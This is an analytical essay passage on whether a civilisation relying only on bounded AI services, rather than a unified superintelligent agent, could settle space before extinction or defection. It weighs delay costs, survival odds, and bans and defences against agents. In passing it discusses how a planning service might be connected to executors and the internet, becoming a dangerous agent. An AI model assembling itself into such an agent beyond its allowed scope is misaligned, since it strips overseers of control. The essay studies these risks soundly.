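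Giving a probe better judgement also makes closure harder. A simple controller can run on crude chips that a small factory might be able to make. Large AI models need far more advanced chips, and every copy of the factory needs its own set. Hein and Baxter estimate that even in the 2050s a spacecraft with the computing power of a human brain would weigh dozens to hundreds of tonnes. A probe could carry enough advanced chips for its first few factories, and later factories could send questions back to those, but the chips would have to keep working for as long as later factories relied on them.

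### People or machines

Human settlers could make decisions on the spot, so they wouldn't need an agent to replace the people at home. On a ship with a few thousand people and a large collection of services, the people would choose what to build and use the services to build it, as in the civilisation they left.

Keeping the people alive is the difficult part. *Building an Interstellar Philosophy* (Centauri Dreams, 2025), which discusses an essay by the planetary scientist Robin Wordsworth, notes that someone in an industrialised country typically depends on 3 to 10 hectares of land and sea. At that rate, 1,000 settlers would need 30 to 100 square kilometres. The International Space Station has cost about $150 billion, has roughly the internal volume of a Boeing 747 and still depends on deliveries from Earth. Experiments with sealed ecosystems have repeatedly run into problems.

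Machines avoid nearly all of this. *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* (2026) notes that they don't need an Earth-like environment and can wait a long time while an industry grows. It predicts that they will depend on Earth longest for high-precision parts, which is consistent with the concern about chips.

The two approaches can be combined. Space Settlement Progress' *Autonomous conversion of asteroids into rotating space settlements* describes David Jensen's proposal for self-replicating robots to turn an asteroid into a spinning habitat before anyone moves in. Machines could do the same at another star and send a signal that the habitat works before a crewed ship begins the journey, which would still take decades or centuries.

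Some writers propose sending frozen embryos, which weigh almost nothing, and having machines raise the children. Hein and Baxter point out that this assumes the machines could supply both the microbes that human bodies depend on and the company of adults. Nobody knows how to replace either. Raising the first generation would also be a poor fit for a bounded service, because good parenting goes beyond a fixed list of tasks.

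Machines are easier to send into space without people, but harder to supervise. A civilisation that wanted to avoid unified agents might reasonably accept a heavier ship that carries people to supervise the machines.

### How far below maturity?

No single number can measure the gap between space-expansion technology and full technological maturity, but the probe needs none of the most demanding items on Bostrom's list. A slow probe to a nearby star could use fission, a large launcher and machinery weighing hundreds of tonnes. If research levelled off once engineers had mastered these, the civilisation would still be far from mature but could settle the galaxy, though it would arrive later.

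Reaching other galaxies requires more advanced technology than expanding within our own. It would take lighter replicators or much better rockets, protection from dust, and machines that work without guidance from home. These advances are still well short of technological maturity, but a premature plateau is more likely to prevent them.

For any civilisation, the largest missing piece is a factory that can make all its own parts and repair itself. A unified agent would need this factory too, along with the same launcher, rocket and shield. The missing piece that most threatens services in particular is reliable judgement on site, when the ground is unsuitable, the furnace has cracked and a radio message takes years to reach the nearest person. For nearby stars, scouts, rehearsals, radio and human crews all offer ways around this problem. Between galaxies, a services-only civilisation would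 have to rely on a programme good enough to need no advice, or on an AI system that counts as a service only because its instructions tell it when to stop.

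## Would a civilisation limited to services last long enough?

Some routes to advanced technology are so slow that a civilisation could die out before completing them, or give in and build a unified agent. In the harsh example with b = 3 and L = 1, a tenfold rise in technology takes 33,300 years at today's research effort and 33 years at a thousand times that effort. The fifth premise of the case for services, that there is enough time, is much easier to defend if the rise takes 33 years than if it takes 33,300.

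### What waiting costs

Distant galaxies are moving out of reach because the space between groups of galaxies is expanding at an accelerating rate. *The Edges of Our Universe*, by the philosopher Toby Ord (2021), calculates that a signal leaving Earth today could eventually reach about 20 billion galaxies, all within 16.5 billion light years. It also calculates that about three of these galaxies pass beyond reach each year, as the reachable volume shrinks by one part in 5 billion.

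A delay of a million years would therefore lose about 0.02 per cent of the galaxies, and a delay of a billion years about 20 per cent. Waiting 33,300 years would lose roughly 100,000 galaxies, less than a thousandth of one per cent of the total. In the harsh example, a hundredfold rise in technology takes 33 million years, and even that delay would lose less than 1 per cent.

Waiting could even let a civilisation reach more galaxies if it led to faster ships. A ship travelling at a constant fraction of light speed can reach the same fraction of the distance that light can, so the volume within reach grows as the cube of the speed. At 80 per cent of light speed, a civilisation could reach about four times as many galaxies as at 50 per cent. If it spent a billion years developing the faster ship, it would still reach more than three times as many. These figures assume that the universe's expansion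 will keep accelerating, as the standard model of cosmology predicts, though Ord cautions that this isn't settled.

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated a different loss, the energy from stars that goes unused. He assumed that the local supercluster contains 10^13 stars, that each could power 10^42 computer operations a second, and that simulating a human mind takes 10^17 operations a second. The stars could then power 10^38 simulated minds at once. If each mind lived for a century, every century of delay would lose 10^38 potential lives, or about 10^29 a second. Even counting only biological people, the loss would exceed ten trillion lives a second.

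Bostrom concluded from these numbers that reducing risk matters more than speed, even though they seem to call for great haste. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of 10 million years loses at most 1 per cent of the time available. He therefore estimated that cutting the risk of extinction or permanent ruin by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. By the same reasoning, a wait of 33,300 years would be justified if it raised the chance of success by about one in 30,000.

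The wasted starlight may matter even less than this. Ord points out that stars turn less than 0.1 per cent of their mass into light, whereas matter falling into a black hole can release 5.7 per cent of its mass as energy. A civilisation that learned to use black holes in this way would have lost only a small share of its usable energy as starlight.

### The people who die in the meantime

Delay looks much worse to people who are alive now. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only their interests, and notes that about 170,000 people die every day. He supposes that the average person has 40 years left without superintelligence. With it, medicine could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, which would raise the figure to about 1,400 years. If launching superintelligence carries a probability x of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

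(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below about 97 per cent.

Bostrom then lets people delay the launch while researchers make it safer. In the simplest version of this model, about 2.5 per cent of people die each year, and waiting another year is worthwhile only if it removes more risk than those deaths add. If the risk of catastrophe falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is about eight months when the risk starts at 20 per cent and about nine years when it starts at 50 per cent. People alive today would gain from a delay of thousands of years only if they could expect to live through it.

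But the comparison depends on how long people would live without superintelligence, and AI services could change that. If services alone raised remaining life expectancy to 700 years, the acceptable risk would fall from 97 per cent to 50 per cent. At 1,400 years, launching a superintelligent agent would offer no gain in lifespan, so no risk would be worth taking for that purpose.

Bostrom writes that if people were confident that age-related decline would slow by 90 per cent within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years for a safer launch. The wait would then expose people to no more risk of death than ten years does now. Medicine is therefore one of the most important things a services-only civilisation could work on, because it would remove people's strongest reason to abandon the policy.

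The 2026 paper doesn't overturn *Astronomical Waste*. Bostrom leaves the impersonal question there, which also counts people who might live in the future, for later work. He had already noted in 2003 that someone who cares only about existing people has more reason to hurry.

### Surviving the wait

A delay that costs little in galaxies can still be fatal if the civilisation doesn't survive it. Suppose it runs the same risk h of ruin every century, where ruin means extinction or any other disaster that ends its research for good. Its chance of lasting T years is

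(1 − h)^(T/100)

The table applies this to four of the waiting times from the growth model. The 333-year wait comes from the harsh example with research a hundred times as fast, and the 2,040-year wait comes from the gentler example at today's level of effort.

| Time needed | 0.1% risk per century | 1% risk per century | 10% risk per century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 years | 99.97% | 99.7% | 97% |
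| 333 years | 99.7% | 97% | 70% |
| 2,040 years | 98% | 81% | 12% |
| 33,300 years | 72% | 3.5% | Practically zero |

Whether the civilisation would last long enough therefore depends largely on how fast services can do research. To have an even chance of lasting 33,300 years, a civilisation must keep its risk of ruin down to about 0.2 per cent per century, whereas it would have the same chance of lasting 33 years with a risk as high as seven in eight per century.

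Nobody knows the true risk of extinction. Our species has existed for about 300,000 years, and with a risk of 0.1 per cent per century it would have had only a 5 per cent chance of lasting that long. Natural disasters therefore probably pose a smaller risk than that, although the evidence is weaker than it looks, since nobody would be here to study the record if our ancestors had died out. We can also learn little from the record about the risk from nuclear weapons and engineered diseases, which are too recent.

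The risk needn't stay constant, either. If it were 1 per cent per century for the first thousand years and 0.01 per cent after that, the chance of lasting 33,300 years would be about 88 per cent instead of 3.5 per cent. Self-sufficient settlements elsewhere in the solar system could help reduce the risk, and they require much less than a starship. Ord compares a civilisation with many independent settlements to a species, which can long outlive any of its members. A collapse that people recover from would do less harm than the formula implies, because it would delay the research without ending it.

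Faster research gives the least protection against dangers created by research itself. A civilisation that finishes in 33 years faces fewer asteroids and wars than one that takes 33,300. But if the research reveals a cheap way to make a deadly virus, both civilisations will discover it, and the faster one will have less time to prepare. Drexler accepts that advanced services could help people who intend harm, but thinks they could also help others detect and stop those people. Even so, a thousandfold increase in speed is a large advantage, which would disappear only if each year became a thousand times as dangerous.

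### Doing without a unified agent

The civilisation also has to keep to its decision not to build a unified agent. If the chance that somebody builds one is 1 per cent each century, the chance that nobody does for 33,300 years is again only 3.5 per cent. People have had writing for little more than 5,000 years, and no law or treaty has lasted nearly that long.

Thirty-three years is a more familiar span for an international agreement. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has been in force since 1970, but nine countries now have nuclear weapons, four more than the treaty recognises. A ban on unified agents that worked equally well might not be enough, because a single agent could end the services-only path.

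The ban would also get harder to enforce, because computing gets cheaper and a services-only civilisation would keep improving its algorithms. Nuclear weapons, by contrast, still require uranium or plutonium. If a unified agent cost $10 billion to build at first and the cost halved every two years, it would cost about $10,000 after 40 years. Bostrom warns that a pause in AI development could last until superintelligence can run on consumer hardware, when nobody could control it.

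Drexler accepts that services would make unified agents easier to build, but he wants to use the same services to prepare defences before such agents exist. Some AI systems would invent attacks and others would design protection against them, in simulations that favoured the attackers. Governments would then install the defences with a wide margin of safety. Afterwards they would watch for dangerous physical capabilities, such as an untrusted group's stock of machinery, and intervene when necessary.

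Drexler thinks well-designed security would need only mild restrictions, while a crude version might require harsh ones. He also points out that the defenders could have far more resources than any attacker. Such security wouldn't require anyone to work out how to give a superintelligent agent the right values, since the aim is to make the world safe even if some agents have the wrong ones.

In the comments on Shah's summary of Drexler's report, Wei Dai challenged this argument by asking why people wouldn't immediately build an agent out of services. Drexler calls the period before agents arrive one of "unopposed preparation", but if someone could use the services just as quickly to build an agent, the defenders might have no head start.

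Shah suggested that Drexler would think there was little to gain from building such an agent, because it wouldn't be much more capable than the services everyone else had. Dai replied that ordinary policing would then be enough, and Drexler would not have needed to describe special defences against agents. Shah then offered a different reason to expect a delay. He said that existing training methods produced systems that worked towards results within a limited time, and that nobody knew how to train one to plan over very long periods.

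Dai wasn't persuaded, because Drexler's own model includes services that help leaders with long-term strategy. Dai asked why someone couldn't connect one of these to a system that carries out plans, and then to the internet. Shah replied that Drexler wouldn't call the result a dangerous kind of agent, partly because people could still read its plans before it acted on them. But Shah agreed that this didn't clearly solve any major problem, and that Drexler's arguments weren't strong enough to settle the matter. Another commenter, Peter McCluskey, thought Drexler would have governments and companies restrict access to the planning services. That works only if responsible organisations are well ahead of everyone else, which McCluskey considered plausible but one of the weakest parts of the analysis.

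Later developments favour Dai on assembly. Developers now routinely connect a model that makes plans to tools that carry them out, and the resulting systems work on tasks that would take a person a day or more. These systems have not yet been shown to pursue a goal for years. The time left to prepare is therefore the time until they can, which could be only a few years if task length keeps growing as it has recently. In that case, governments would have to start work on Drexler's defences very soon, using services much weaker than the ones he had in mind.

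Procrastination might help a ban to last. Bostrom describes how people can put off a frightening step indefinitely, like a swimmer who keeps deciding to enter the cold water a little later. Each generation of leaders might prefer to leave superintelligence to the next. He regards this as a danger, because people could lose the benefits of superintelligence for ever, but a services-only civilisation would need this delay to continue. He also thinks that competition would probably end it unless one government or international body were in control. A body with that much power could itself become tyrannical.

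### What current proposals would allow

Proposals to restrict superintelligence differ in how much room they leave for services. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, argues against building systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence, but supports powerful AI tools that lack at least one of the three. Today's leading models are already general and in many ways highly intelligent, so in practice developers would have to limit their autonomy. Of the three proposals described here, this is the closest to Drexler's model.

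The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in the US Congress in September 2026, goes further. The bill, which hasn't become law, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. The magazine Reason (2026) argues in *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* that the bill would cover systems already in use. If so, it would stop many services along with any agents.

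Casar has also called for a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI. This would affect services too, because Drexler's model depends on services that develop better services. Without them, research effort might never grow a thousandfold, and the civilisation would be closer to the 33,300-year path than to the 33-year one. A law that kept people safe from unified agents could therefore expose them to other dangers for much longer.

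The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit, proposes postponing superintelligence until 2040. According to Axios' *First look*, its plan calls for the major powers to agree to a slowdown that the United States and China could verify. Companies would reveal everything about their work except their models' weights, the numbers learned in training. Several companies in different countries would then move towards superintelligence slowly and openly. Daniel Kokotajlo, a member of the group, admits that the people who could adopt the plan will probably not listen.

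This plan is a delay, with superintelligence expected at the end of it. In most of the examples, fourteen years is too short for services to reach technological maturity. Even if research effort rose a thousandfold tomorrow, technology in the harsh example would reach ten times today's level only around 2060. But the extra years could give governments time to build defences and decide whether they want a unified agent.

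None of the three proposals is a plan for reaching technological maturity through services alone, and few people seem to be working towards one. This makes it less likely that people will rely on services alone, but it doesn't affect whether services could reach maturity. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that services would reach it if people kept to them, and a 20 per cent chance that people will. The chance that both happen is then 16 per cent, and most of the doubt is about what people will choose. If someone builds a unified agent in 2040 and it designs the first starship, nobody will learn whether services could have designed one.
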